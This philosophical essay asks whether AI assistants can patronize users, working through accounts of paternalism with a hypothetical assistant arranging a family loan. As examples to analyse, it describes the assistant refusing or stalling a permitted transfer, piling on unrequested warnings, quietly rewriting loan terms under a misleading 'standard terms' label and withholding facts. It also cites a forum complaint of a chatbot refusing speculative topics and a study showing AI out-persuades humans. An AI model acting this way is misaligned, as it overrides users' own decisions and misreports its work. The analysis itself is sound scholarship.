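# Whether AI systems can be patronizing toward humans, and what that would consist of

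## What does it mean to patronize someone?

To patronize someone is to treat a competent person, usually in a kindly manner, as if they were less able to understand, judge or cope than one should assume. People have long accused doctors, charities, officials and relatives of this, and they can now accuse AI systems of it too. People ask these systems about money, illness and law, and on many such questions the system has better knowledge and judgment than the person asking. Whether it can patronize that person, in a sense that matters morally, depends on what patronizing consists of, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think the wrong lies in a careless belief about the person. Others think it lies in the control the act takes from her, in what it implies about her, or in the rank it gives her.

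Suppose a retired bookkeeper wants to lend part of her savings to her nephew's bakery. She asks a highly capable assistant to draw up the agreement, work out a repayment schedule and then move the money. The assistant knows much more than she does about lending to small businesses and how such loans go wrong. But she knows her nephew, she read balance sheets for a living, and the money is hers. For now, the assistant could be a person or a machine, as long as it is better at arranging such loans than she is and means well. Whether a machine can hold beliefs or attitudes is a separate problem.

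### Restriction without insult, insult without restriction

Paternalism can occur without patronizing anyone, though people often use "patronizing" and "paternalistic" interchangeably because the two so often occur together. Paternalism is limiting or taking over a person's choice, without their consent, for their own good. A law that makes everyone wear a seat belt does that to any driver who would rather not, yet hardly anyone feels talked down to by it. The law applies to everyone, including the legislators who voted for it, so it doesn't single anyone out as a poor judge of risk. Most drivers could also accept the reasoning behind it. Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, suggests that people might agree to compulsory seat belts because they know how readily they trade future benefits for present ones. Jessica Begon (2016), in *Recent Work on: Paternalism*,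 a survey of the philosophical literature, lists seat-belt laws among the measures that many people support even though they would call themselves anti-paternalists.

An assistant can also patronize someone without overriding her choices. Suppose a bookkeeper asks whether interest should accrue monthly or yearly. Before answering, the assistant tells her that the question is wonderfully sharp and that it's impressive she thought of it. It then does everything she asked. She has lost no options or money, but she has every reason to be annoyed, because the praise implies that someone who keeps accounts for a living wasn't expected to know what interest is.

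An AI assistant can take away a person's choice and talk down to her in the same refusal. Suppose a woman tells an assistant to move her money. It declines, saying that these arrangements get terribly complicated and that it would hate to see her lose sleep, and asks whether she wouldn't rather enjoy her savings. With this explanation, the assistant treats her as someone who cannot live with an ordinary risk.

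Condescension is speaking or acting as if coming down to another person's lower level, and it is mostly a matter of manner. (The word was once a compliment to people of high rank who were at ease with their inferiors.) An assistant condescends to a user if it explains compound interest with a story about jam tarts. It can also patronize her without a condescending tone, by writing in professional prose but leaving out the clause on default because it guesses that she would not follow it. This is patronizing even though she may never find out.

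David Beglin (2020), in *Unconditional Forgiveness and Normative Condescension*, finds a less obvious example in forgiveness. If the nephew misses a payment and his aunt immediately forgives him, regardless of what he thinks he owes her, she fails to take seriously his view of what has happened between them. Her forgiveness looks very kind and doesn't restrict him, but Beglin argues that it belittles the place of his moral agency in their relationship. He does not conclude that such forgiveness is always wrong.

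### Whose decision is it?

Dworkin's analysis of paternalism is the usual starting point. An agent acts paternalistically toward another person, by doing something or by leaving it undone, when:

1. the act or omission interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the agent does not have the person's consent;
3. the agent's only reason is a belief that the person will be better off for it, or that it serves her interests, values or good.

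Dworkin acknowledges problems with all three conditions and calls the first the trickiest. A father who doubts that one of his children can handle money leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to use it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has interfered with. The assistant's refusal raises the same doubt. It has plainly interfered with the bookkeeper's liberty if it controls her account and will not release her savings, but perhaps not if it merely declines to draft the agreement and she can go to a lawyer instead. If it has not interfered, the refusal fails the first condition for paternalism but is still patronizing, which seems a good reason not to treat patronizing as a kind of paternalism.

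Acting without someone's consent, as in the second condition, differs from acting against her will, because she may not know that anything is happening. The word "only" in the third condition is probably too strong, since an assistant may hold the money back partly for her sake and partly because someone fears a lawsuit. *Internal and External Paternalism* offers a looser definition, which requires only that one person interferes with another's decision-making for that person's good, whether against her will, without her consent, or with indifference to what she values. This definition would include an assistant that leaves every option open but steers her by what it omits.

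Dworkin separates the definition of paternalism from the question of when it is justified. A soft paternalist would step in only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows what she is doing. In John Stuart Mill's standard example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist could stop him to make sure he knows about the damage, but would have to let him go on if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Dworkin also distinguishes mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. The bookkeeper is mistaken about a fact if she thinks the loan carries a government guarantee. Preferring that her nephew have a bakery over having a larger balance is a matter of values, and only what Dworkin calls a strong paternalist would overrule her on that.

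Autonomy, which the first condition mentions, is a person's power to form her own idea of a good life and to pursue it free of pressure, coercion and manipulation. Begon gives the philosopher Joel Feinberg's list of what can keep a choice from being voluntary: coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning, or a lack of careful thought. Few decisions are free of all of these, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Carl Fox (2019) argues in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?* that people secure one another's status as agents by drawing a boundary around certain decisions as each person's own, and that whoever acts inside another person's boundary calls her status into question. The decision to lend one's own savings to one's own nephew is well inside that boundary.

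The competence threshold is the level of ability above which a person has the right to decide for herself, however able others are. A threshold is needed because ability comes in degrees and the right to decide mostly does not. If the bookkeeper is above the threshold, the assistant may be ten times better than she is at pricing risk, but that gives it no claim to the decision.

Begon shows how hard it is to draw the line. Any strict cut-off on a sliding scale looks arbitrary. Whoever sets it may also build in an existing distrust of certain groups, or of anyone inclined to make certain choices. If an old woman lends money to family, for example, other people might take her choice as proof that she has lost her judgment. Begon discusses Steven Wall's proposal that the right to decide should grow stronger as the choice becomes more autonomous. This makes the cut-off less abrupt, but someone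 still has to decide where the strong protection begins. People below the line may have some claim to liberty too. Some people above it prefer to decide on impulse, which makes their choices less voluntary by Feinberg's tests but doesn't make anyone else eager to decide for them.

A person's standing calls for recognition respect, which means giving that standing its due weight. Stephen Darwall introduced the term in 1977 and contrasted it with appraisal respect, a high opinion of someone's character or skill. Clara Lingle explains in *Rethinking Respect* that people can respect a decision they think is poor, usually just by not interfering with it, but can't respect a person's character while thinking poorly of it. In Fox's example, Serena Williams deserves more appraisal respect than he does on a tennis court, but they have exactly the same rights as moral agents. So the assistant can believe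 the loan is bad business, and tell the bookkeeper so, while still respecting her decision.

Lingle doubts that Darwall identified the most basic form of respect, because his account doesn't explain why both attitudes count as respect. She proposes that the basic form is an inclination to take up another person's perspective because one values it. Someone with that inclination tries to understand what the other person thinks and is open to being influenced by her. On this view, recognition respect consists in behaving as someone with that inclination would, whether or not one has it. If Lingle is right, the assistant could observe all of the bookkeeper's rights but show no interest in why she wants to make the loan, and it would then lack the form of respect from which the rest derives.

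### Belief, act, message or rank

Shiffrin, Quong and Cornell, whose theories are among the most relevant to the question, try to explain what is wrong with paternalism. Kathleen Connelly's doctoral dissertation, *Blame, Respect, and a Novel Account of Patronizing*, starts from patronizing itself, and in particular from the odd fact that it can hurt to escape blame. Suppose the bookkeeper sends her nephew the wrong figures and the assistant assures her that nobody could expect her to keep track of such things. The assistant has excused her, but she would rather have been told off.

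On Connelly's underestimation account, A patronizes B when A underestimates some valuable rational capacity of B's, does so because A took less care than such a judgment requires, and was careless partly in failing to attend properly to B as an agent. All three conditions are necessary. If the bookkeeper can no longer follow the figures, a low estimate of her ability is not an underestimate. If the assistant studied her letters closely and they happened to mislead it, it made an honest mistake. If it misread a digit in a test score, it was careless, but not in its attention to her as someone who acts for reasons.

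The account works best for people whom others excuse from blame altogether. On many views, judging someone blameworthy means judging that she can respond to reasons, and Connelly argues that people too readily assume that those with mental disabilities cannot, sometimes with devastating later effects. She thinks society systematically patronizes some marginalized people, including autistic people. She also recognizes that the duty not to blame people unfairly can conflict with the duty not to patronize them, since anyone anxious about the first can easily fail in the second. In these cases, the excuser does not take over anyone's decision and need not even speak.

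David Enoch, whose argument Fox reports, says a mere judgment cannot wrong anyone, because what to believe about a person's abilities is a question of evidence and nobody has a moral claim on other people's good opinion. Connelly could reply that, under her second and third conditions, A is at fault for how A reached the judgment and may still think as poorly of B as careful attention warrants.

A harder case for Connelly is someone who knows that a person is capable but talks down to them anyway. Suppose a bank clerk has read the bookkeeper's file and knows she could run the branch, but still addresses her in the slow sing-song that the bank's script prescribes for customers over seventy. Since the clerk doesn't underestimate her, Connelly has to say either that the clerk isn't patronizing her or that whoever wrote the script is the one doing so. The second answer is reasonable, but it seems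 odd that it clears the clerk of blame.

Seana Shiffrin would ask whether the clerk had taken over something that was the bookkeeper's to decide or do. Her definition of paternalism, which Fox quotes in full, is the standard statement of the substitution account. It sets four conditions for A's behavior toward B to be paternalistic. The behavior must aim to have (or avoid) some effect on B or on the area where B legitimately acts for herself. It must substitute A's judgment or agency for B's. It must concern B's own interests or other matters legitimately under B's control. And A must act because A thinks A's own judgment or agency in those matters is, or probably is, in some respect better than B's.

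An example from Fox shows the appeal of this view. Angus is trying to give up smoking. His brother Malcolm, who knows that the first week is the worst, buys up Angus's favorite brand from the local shops first thing every morning. Malcolm violates no right, and Angus may even end up with more freedom than before, since he wants to quit. But Malcolm still treated him like a child, because he bypassed Angus's reasoning when he could have talked to him.

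On Shiffrin's account, A can be paternalistic toward B without acting for B's good. In one of her examples of paternalism, a member of a conference audience is asking an important question badly, and a colleague interrupts and asks it properly because she wants it answered. Jonathan Quong thinks this account is too broad. He requires both that A try to improve B's welfare, or otherwise promote B's good, in some decision or situation that B faces, and that A be motivated by a negative judgment about B's ability to handle it well, even given the relevant information.

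Fox treats the two definitions as closely related, which is accurate enough for his purposes, but the difference between them matters a good deal for a more capable agent. Shiffrin's last condition is that A thinks A would handle the matter better than B. Quong's is that A thinks B lacks the rationality, willpower or emotional control that the decision needs. The assistant may correctly believe that it would judge the loan better than the bookkeeper, and also believe that she is fully able to judge it. If it then withholds the money because it thinks its judgment is better, it meets Shiffrin's condition but not Quong's.

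Neither version accounts well for gushing praise, which can be patronizing without replacing the bookkeeper's judgment with anyone else's. A defender could say that such praise is a sign of someone who would take over if given the chance. That defense seems weak, because her complaint is about what the praise implied, and she has that complaint whatever the assistant does next.

In *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), Nicolas Cornell gives an expressive account, on which a paternalistic act implies that the actor knows better than the other person about something within that person's control. He argues that the act is impermissible to the extent that implying this is offensive, so it wrongs the person in the way an insult does.

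Cornell reaches this view by ruling out two rival explanations of what makes paternalism objectionable. The first is coercion. He imagines a husband who turns up at his spouse's office on a Friday, says he has had the day's meetings moved and has rented a sailboat, and more or less drags the spouse out of the door. A second husband always respects his spouse's choice to work late, but he hides the BlackBerry, rearranges the home office to make it awkward to work in, urges their daughter to phone and say she misses her parent, and is slow to pass on messages from work. The second husband's interference is much easier to resist, yet Cornell finds it a good deal worse, so force cannot be the measure of what is objectionable in paternalism.

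Cornell also rejects the other rival view, that paternalism depends on intention. He borrows a case from Judith Thomson in which Alfred gives his dying wife what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure. Alfred is wicked, but giving her the cure is surely permissible. Cornell concludes that intentions affect how we should judge the agent, but not whether the act is permissible. He adds that legislators vote for a motorcycle-helmet law for many reasons, from concern for riders to donations from helmet makers, and that we can call the law paternalistic without sorting these out. People can also be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger forbids climbing on some rocks to protect rare lichens, without thinking about climbers, and the climbers reasonably resent the sign. A father buys his grown daughter a business suit that doesn't fit the life she leads. Cornell says that explaining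 the innocent motive does not necessarily remove the wrong.

This theory of paternalism applies to patronizing more easily than the others do. It covers both the praise and the clerk with the script. It also makes context important, since, as Cornell remarks, the same advice can express a sense of superiority or thoughtful care. Fox objects that the theory lets in too much. If any act that a stranger could reasonably read as paternalistic is therefore paternalistic, then so is what the ranger did about the lichens. The clause on default that the assistant silently left out raises the opposite problem, because nobody received a message. Cornell could answer that an act has its meaning with or without an audience, as a slur muttered in an empty room is still a slur, but it is then harder to explain how the bookkeeper's complaint is about an insult. If she ever learns of the omission, her objection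 will probably be that the assistant was managing her.

Relational egalitarians such as Elizabeth Anderson hold that equality is chiefly about how people stand toward one another and only derivatively about how much each of them has. The status account applies this idea to patronizing. It holds that A wrongs B by treating an equal as an inferior, someone to look after or handle and to whom A owes no explanation. This account is partly a reconstruction, because Anderson's theory is about equality. Part of it comes from Quong, who argues that one of the two wrongs in paternalism is that the paternalist treats the other person as having a lower status than his own. Another part comes from Humphries (2021), who argues that recognition respect is largely a matter of social standing. For others to recognize someone as an agent, she must actually be able to hold them to account, and it is not enough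 that they see her as the sort of being who could.

This account is most convincing when applied to a refusal given without reasons. Suppose a bookkeeper asks why a transfer has not gone through, and the assistant tells her not to worry about it. Even if the assistant has judged her abilities carefully and accurately, and its tone is level, she can neither make it explain itself nor overrule it, and equals do not relate to each other that way. The account also handles the seat-belt law easily, since that law puts no driver below any other.

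The status account does not distinguish patronizing someone from being rude to them. A landowner who walks past the village grocer without a nod treats an equal as an inferior, but nobody would say that he patronized the grocer, because he showed no kindness and made no judgment about the grocer's abilities. It is also unclear whether a physicist patronizes an old friend, a fellow physicist and his equal in every way, when he explains her own result to her over lunch. On the status account, he does so only if something in the exchange ranks one of them above the other.

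### Is there anything special about the insult?

Fox argues that paternalism has no insult of its own, since the rude landowner and the meddling assistant both treat someone as counting for less than she does. He adopts David Archard's view that an insult is an expressive act at which it is reasonable to take offense, and that it is morally bad because it lacks recognition respect. A paternalist lacks this respect, and so does a burglar who steals a television, because both dismiss the idea that the other person is a moral agent with rights. The owner is usually too frightened or angry to notice the burglar's insult, but on reflection can see that it is the same one the paternalist gives.

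Fox considers two arguments that paternalism is a distinct kind of insult. The first is that people's own welfare is the most important area they control, so trespassing on it insults them more deeply. Fox replies that a deeper insult is not necessarily a different kind of insult, and that some other offense could always be as grave. The second is that paternalism adds a lack of appraisal respect, meaning a low opinion of the other person's abilities, to the lack of recognition respect. Fox sides with Enoch in rejecting this. Someone who refuses to admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken, and she may think him a fool, but he doesn't owe her an apology. In a footnote, Fox makes an exception for discrimination that discounts the achievements and credibility of particular groups. This exception is large, and it comes close to the treatment of disabled people that Connelly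 has in mind.

Fox thinks paternalism is distinctive because the paternalist cares about the other person and acts for her sake. This acknowledges that she matters, which softens the insult and partly excuses him if he turns out to be wrong. The care must be real. An impartial utilitarian who interferes with people to raise total happiness may do each of them good without caring about any of them. Someone who steals to give to the poor has some excuse, but he insults his victims as much as any other thief would, because his concern is for the poor, not for them. Fox says paternalism still hurts so much because it mostly happens in close relationships, where people fear that pity has replaced respect. He warns that it often defeats itself for the same reason, since a person's standing and her relationships are part of the good the paternalist is trying to protect.

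The other accounts have replies to this objection, some stronger than others. It barely affects Connelly's account. The burglar may think highly of the householder's intelligence and may have spent weeks planning around it, so he need not share the patronizer's careless underestimate. Shiffrin and Quong can grant that all disrespect belongs to one family and reply that the burglar doesn't claim to be deciding on the owner's behalf. Fox partly concedes this when he says that the way the insult comes about is special, though the insult itself is not, and the dispute then starts to look verbal.

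Cornell adds that "you don't count" and "you can't manage" are different messages that call for different answers. The owner of the television is told that she doesn't count, and she can simply assert her right to it. The bookkeeper is told that she can't manage, so she has to prove that she is competent, which is a small humiliation in itself. Cornell also distinguishes judging agents from judging acts. On that view, care makes the assistant less blameworthy but leaves the refusal just as objectionable. Fox goes further and claims that care makes the insult smaller.

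A defender of the status account would agree with most of Fox's diagnosis, since Fox himself says that paternalism treats a person as less than a full moral equal. They would disagree about whether the paternalist's care makes this less objectionable. Fox observes that helping people in this way treats them as we treat children, as imperfect, developing agents who need assistance. He offers this as a mitigating consideration, but an egalitarian would object to being treated like a child in the first place.

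Fox seems right that the insult in paternalism belongs to a wider family of insults, and his opponents can accept this without giving up their position. His claim about care is much less convincing for patronizing than for paternalism, because the kindly manner makes patronizing so hard to protest. If the bookkeeper objects to the praise, she looks ungrateful. Fox may well be right that indifference would be worse, but that gives her no reason to put up with the praise. His view also fits awkwardly with the seat-belt law. He holds that even a justified paternalistic intervention is presumptively insulting, yet it is difficult to name anyone whom the law presumptively insults, though his concern is mainly with dealings between individuals.

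The accounts diverge over the bakery loan because each makes something different necessary:

| Account | What it requires | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimation | A false belief: a careless, too-low estimate of her rational capacities | Any outward act or word |
| Substitution | An act that puts another's judgment in place of hers | A false belief about her |
| Expressive | A message that she cannot judge well for herself | Any particular belief or intention |
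| Status | A ranking that places an equal below the one who deals with her | A low estimate of her abilities |

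## What would a more capable agent do that is patronizing?

An assistant that knows more about lending than the bookkeeper could patronize her at almost any stage of the bakery loan. It might override or quietly change her decisions, keep information from her, simplify when nobody asked it to, soothe feelings she never mentioned, praise her for something ordinary, excuse her when she was at fault, or steer her with arguments. Each of these acts looks much the same from outside as an innocent one, and the difference usually lies in what the assistant assumes about her. The four accounts disagree about which acts are wrong.

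### Her decision and her information

Suppose she tells the assistant to lend £30,000 at 2% interest over ten years. It thinks this is far too generous, so it drafts the agreement at 5% over six years and labels the figures "standard terms". It assumes that the better judge of interest rates should set the rate and that telling her would start an avoidable argument, but it need not think she is stupid. On the substitution account this is plainly wrong. The underestimation account has more trouble explaining why, because the assistant may judge her abilities accurately, and even think highly of them, but trust its own more.

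*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2017) defends a view close to the substitution account and adds a way to rank offenses. It divides rational agency into the powers of recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, and counts a paternalistic act as worse the more it supplants them. On this view, overruling someone's ends is generally worse than overruling her choice of means. An assistant that raises the rate because it thinks she should care less about her nephew and more about her own comfort does worse than one that accepts her aim and quietly moves the payment dates to suit the bakery's cash flow, though the second assistant should still have told her.

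An assistant can sometimes change a user's instruction without disrespecting her. If she types 20% where her three earlier messages had 2%, it should correct the figure and mark the correction. If she told it in January to hold any transfer above £10,000 for two days, it carries out her own decision when it holds one she requests later.

An assistant that withholds information leaves the decision to her in name only. Suppose it discovers that the nephew's last business closed owing a flour supplier £8,000, and leaves this out of its summary because the news would upset her and she would probably lend anyway. It is assuming that she can't bear the fact or wouldn't use it properly. On the substitution account, it has decided for her what matters to her choice. On the underestimation account, it is at fault if it had no good reason to think her so fragile. But if the nephew had told the assistant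 about the debt in confidence, it could properly keep the details to itself while telling her that there is something she should ask him about before she signs.

An assistant can also refuse to discuss something. She asks what would happen if she borrowed against her house to make the loan bigger, and it replies that this isn't worth getting into. Daniel Galley's doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion* (2026), describes a similar case between humans. David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, gets talking to Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who thinks the science is a government fabrication. He has the evidence ready for his lecture but doesn't share it with her because he decides she is incapable of weighing it. Galley argues that David treats Rebecca paternalistically, even though he does nothing to her, because he avoids giving his reasons out of distrust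 in her capacity to engage with them, and assumes that he judges her competence better than she does.

Galley takes the idea that an omission can be paternalistic from Seana Shiffrin, who imagines someone refusing to help with a carpentry project because the other person leans on people too much. She thinks an unexplained refusal on those grounds is paternalistic, but that it stops being so if the refuser explains the reasons and persuades him to do the work himself. Galley distinguishes distrust of a person's judgment from distrust of their will, in answer to the objection that explaining makes things worse by revealing the distrust. A family that confronts an alcoholic doubts his will but trusts him to see the point once they make it. If they thought talking was useless, they would be distrusting his judgment too. An assistant that tells the bookkeeper it won't draft a second mortgage,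 because she would lose the house after one bad year on her pension, is at least relying on her to follow the reasoning, and she can reply that she has another pension.

Galley allows people to skip an argument for reasons unrelated to distrust, such as being tired or wanting to drink their coffee in peace. An assistant that a bank has set up only to make transfers has a similar excuse, since it refuses everyone. Fritz (2020), in *Ethics and Epistemic Hopelessness*, discusses the judgment David makes, that someone is epistemically hopeless about a claim, meaning roughly that she can't come to see its truth by rational means. Fritz argues that this judgment can be a way of giving up on her, but it can also be a sign of respect. If the bookkeeper has heard every argument against lending to family and still disagrees, she may well prefer an assistant that drops the subject.

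Some users already complain of this treatment. In *The Virtual Mother-in-Law*, a forum post, a user says Anthropic's chatbot Claude would refuse to continue when a conversation moved from mainstream science to speculative or pseudo-scientific ideas, though it might answer the same question in a new conversation. The user calls this "epistemic paternalism" and would prefer that Claude flag its concerns and keep talking. A commenter who moved a conversation from growing peppers to astrology had a good discussion, so the post is weak evidence of how Claude usually behaves, but the user's distinction between flagging a concern and refusing to discuss the subject is still useful.

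Simplifying an answer without being asked is similar to withholding information, but milder. Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a full schedule with interest and principal split out for each month, and the assistant sends a single monthly figure with a note that this is all she needs to worry about. The assistant assumes that the table would confuse her. The underestimation account explains this case well, because her request was itself evidence of her ability. On the expressive account, the note is worse than the missing table. A short answer would be unobjectionable if the assistant had attached the table, or if she had asked twice what "principal" meant. People simplify for everybody, including experts in a hurry, and a short answer is insulting only when it depends on a poor guess about what the person can understand.

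### Feelings, praise and excuses

A user writes, "Please send the money today." The assistant replies that it can tell she's anxious and that family pressure can make anyone rush, though she mentioned neither anxiety nor pressure. It has treated her instruction as a sign of distress.

Galley calls this kind of treatment the "objective attitude", the philosopher P. F. Strawson's term for seeing what a person says or does as the effect of causes one has to manage rather than as something to answer. Galley also retells two imagined cases from Mark Schroeder. In the first, Schroeder's wife compliments the jasmine vine he is growing, and he wonders whether she is only cheerful because she found a coin in a vending machine. This diminishes her, because he stops treating her remark as an opinion about the vine. In the second, she says the vine is growing too slowly, and he puts this down to a bad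 day at work. Here the same sort of explanation is generous. Schroeder thinks we should interpret people charitably, and that sometimes the charitable reading is that a remark wasn't really theirs.

An assistant is being kind when it attributes the bookkeeper's curt message to a long day, but if it attributes her wish to lend money to loneliness, it dismisses a judgment it could have discussed with her. The status account best explains the complaint, since equals respond to each other's reasons rather than diagnose them. The expressive account also applies, because the assistant tells her its diagnosis. The substitution account barely applies if the money goes out on time.

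If she had written that she hadn't slept for a week over the loan, a kind word would be a reply to what she said. The assistant may also ask whether anyone has phoned to hurry her, because fraudsters do hurry people and the question lets her explain her situation. Asking is especially reasonable if the assistant asks every customer this before a large first transfer. Galley's advice to David also applies here. When someone seems to have gone wrong, he should look for an error in her reasoning before concluding that she is incapable of reasoning. If the assistant points out that her forecast has the bakery selling every loaf every day, she can check the forecast, but she has nothing to check if it suggests that she is too fond of her nephew to see clearly.

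Sofia Jeppsson and Daphne Brandenburg (2022) argue in *Patronizing Praise* that praise, like blame, can express a failure to respect someone's equal worth as a person, and that it is often more insidious because its apparent good intentions make it harder to recognize and object to. Praise also gets much less scrutiny than blame, because most people assume that it does no harm. In what they call hypocritical praise, the praiser applies more demanding moral standards to the other person than to themselves. An assistant would do this if it applauded the bookkeeper for admitting an arithmetic slip but glossed over its own. Jeppsson and Brandenburg also describe obstructionist praise, which loosely corresponds to blaming people for wrongs in which one is complicit, and which also implies that some standards bind only others. An assistant would come close to this if it buried the transfer button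 under four warnings and then commended her patience.

Jeppsson and Brandenburg also discuss praise that misjudges someone because of race, gender, class or another irrelevant feature. The philosopher Jules Holroyd has since written a book on such praise, and lists theirs among the work that prompted it in an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight Oppressive Praise* (2026). In Open for Debate's *Oppressive Praise* (2025), Holroyd explains that we generally praise people for exceeding our expectations, so a compliment can reveal what the expectation was. A Black participant in a study of everyday slights recalled being told "You articulate so well", and wondered whether the speaker thought that someone with a bachelor's degree had failed seventh-grade English. The writer Aubrey Gordon was told she was brave to wear an unremarkable dress, a compliment that makes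 sense only if a fat woman ought to be ashamed of her body.

When the assistant congratulates the bookkeeper on reading the contract to the end, it shows that it expected little of a retired woman. The same sentence might be fair praise for her twenty-two-year-old nephew if he has never finished a contract. She would probably be pleased to be complimented for finding a mistake that the bank's lawyer had missed. On the expressive account, the praise for finishing the contract is patronizing because it conveys a low expectation of her. Jeppsson and Brandenburg's appeal to equal worth is closer to the status account, and it has the advantage of covering hypocritical praise, which need not involve a low opinion of her abilities.

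Excusing someone can demean her in a similar way. The bookkeeper promises to sign by Friday so that her nephew can put down a deposit on an oven. She forgets, and he loses the oven. When she brings it up, the assistant tells her that these deadlines confuse everybody and she shouldn't give it another thought. It has assumed that nobody could expect her to meet a deadline. Connelly would call this patronizing because the assistant carelessly underestimates a woman who met deadlines for a living.

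Connelly uses such cases to test theories of blame. She argues that a good theory has to explain how withholding blame can be patronizing, and she thinks attributionist theories can't. Attributionists hold, roughly, that a person is to blame when what she did reflects her own attitudes or values, whether or not she was able to respond to better reasons. On that view, declining to blame the bookkeeper may imply only that her forgetting showed no ill will toward her nephew, which isn't insulting. Connelly can say that a careless refusal to blame the bookkeeper treats her as unable to respond to reasons. An attributionist might answer that the insult comes only from the careless estimate of her abilities and reveals nothing about blame. That reply has some force, but it doesn't explain why people hear that estimate so clearly in an excuse.

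If the bank's signing page was down all Friday, the excuse is simply accurate. The assistant could also be gentle without denying her fault, by saying that she did forget, that her nephew has every right to be cross, and that the supplier has another oven in stock. On the status account, the original excuse excludes her from the people who answer to one another. Humphries argues that recognition requires the power to hold others to account, and presumably it also requires being held to account oneself.

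### When the agent gives good reasons

The philosopher George Tsai claims in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) that even arguing openly with someone, which looks like the respectful alternative to all of this, can be paternalistic. In his main example, which Galley quotes, Peter's daughter Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programs in philosophy, and has another month to choose. Peter thinks she will fail to consider everything she should. That same evening he presents her with income statistics, placement data, labor-market forecasts and testimonials about how each profession treats women. He makes it plain that he wants her to choose law, and he isn't open to hearing that he is wrong.

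Tsai thinks Peter has wronged Claire, even though nothing in the example suggests that he lies and he doesn't threaten to stop paying her rent. This is because his behavior meets three conditions that are together sufficient for paternalism. Peter acts out of distrust in Claire's capacity to gather and weigh evidence in a way that serves her well-being. He conveys that distrust to her, directly or indirectly. He also intrudes on her deliberation, so that she cannot engage with the reasons independently, as she must for the decision to be fully her own.

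Giving someone reasons leaves the choice with them, but it can still take over much of the deciding. Claire can ignore the statistics and enroll in philosophy, so Peter differs from a father who secretly withdraws her applications. But deciding also includes working out what to find out, whom to ask and how much each answer should count, and Peter has done most of that for her. Similarly, the bookkeeper might plan to spend Sunday going through the bakery's accounts, only for the assistant to send her fourteen sound reasons against the loan on Friday night. She is still free to lend, but she can no longer discover the weak points herself, which she is good at and may have been looking forward to.

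Galley has a better reply, which is that Tsai's conditions are matters of degree. Any attempt to persuade involves some distrust, since we have no reason to argue with someone we trust completely to get it right, and also some trust, since we can't reason with someone we think incapable of following. On this view, Peter is objectionable because of the volume of material, the timing, his air of certainty and above all his refusal to let Claire persuade him in turn. If he had offered her one article she might have missed, with some hesitation, and been willing to hear her answer, he would still have met all three conditions to a small extent, and nobody would mind. So the three conditions can't be sufficient as they stand. Tsai himself accepts that hedging and acknowledging whose decision it is can make the difference.

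Galley's objection succeeds against the definition but does not refute Tsai's main point, because giving someone true and relevant reasons can still be disrespectful if the speaker gives too many, too early, with no interest in a reply. Galley concedes something similar when he discusses what he calls subtle deference. A persuader may expect the other person to appreciate the reasons but leave her no room to argue back, which expresses an "authoritative air". An assistant that is usually right about loans could easily behave this way.

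Philosophers also disagree about why persuasion like Peter's is wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, agrees with him that people are too quick to equate rational persuasion with respectful treatment. But it says such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the hearer's will, not because it makes her life less valuable. By that test, if the bookkeeper had asked the assistant to try to talk her out of the loan, the same fourteen reasons would not have gone against her will. The test is less helpful when the hearer has said nothing either way, as in Claire's case. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically so, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge or understanding, which describes the spoiled Sunday quite well.

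Framing is harder to spot than argument. Suppose the assistant knows that she prides herself on prudence. It presents turning her nephew down as what any careful bookkeeper would do, and it mentions the £30,000 she could lose before the good chance of full repayment. Everything it says is true. Colin Marshall's *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* describes a problem with arguing against beliefs that people hold largely for personal reasons and also regard as proof of their good sense. Ignoring the personal reasons is insensitive, and bringing them up is uncivil. Working on them without mentioning them is like pulling a puppet's strings. Marshall is writing mainly about politics, but a woman's faith in her nephew fits the description. He doesn't conclude that such persuasion is always wrong, and he thinks that fully informed, rational consent can remove the disrespect altogether.

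### What greater capability adds

Peter needed only a laptop and an evening, and an ordinary bank clerk could do all seven acts. Greater capability could make some of them rarer. A system with a good user model (an accurate representation of the person it is dealing with) would know that she kept accounts for a living, so it would have less reason to oversimplify or to express surprise that she reads contracts.

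The same knowledge makes steering much more effective. If the assistant can predict which of the fourteen reasons she would find hardest to resist, and in what order, it comes close to choosing the outcome when it chooses the reasons. The reply that the choice remains hers is then much weaker than it was for Claire, who had known her father's methods all her life. Friends also guess what will move each other, but they guess badly, and each can usually see what the other is doing.

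The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems have become is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint from June 2026 that has since been revised. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000.

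The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than members of the public. After 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, the gap was still 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words in under a second. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

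These experiments did not test for patronizing, and the persuaders were trying to win people over to a policy or a charity, not to serve the hearer's own good. The experiments also don't show that the AI won by reading people better. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute its advantage mostly to the amount of information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation when unconstrained, and 12 when they slowed it down. The AI's advantage depended on delivering far more material, far faster, than another person could, which is uncomfortably close to what Peter did to Claire.

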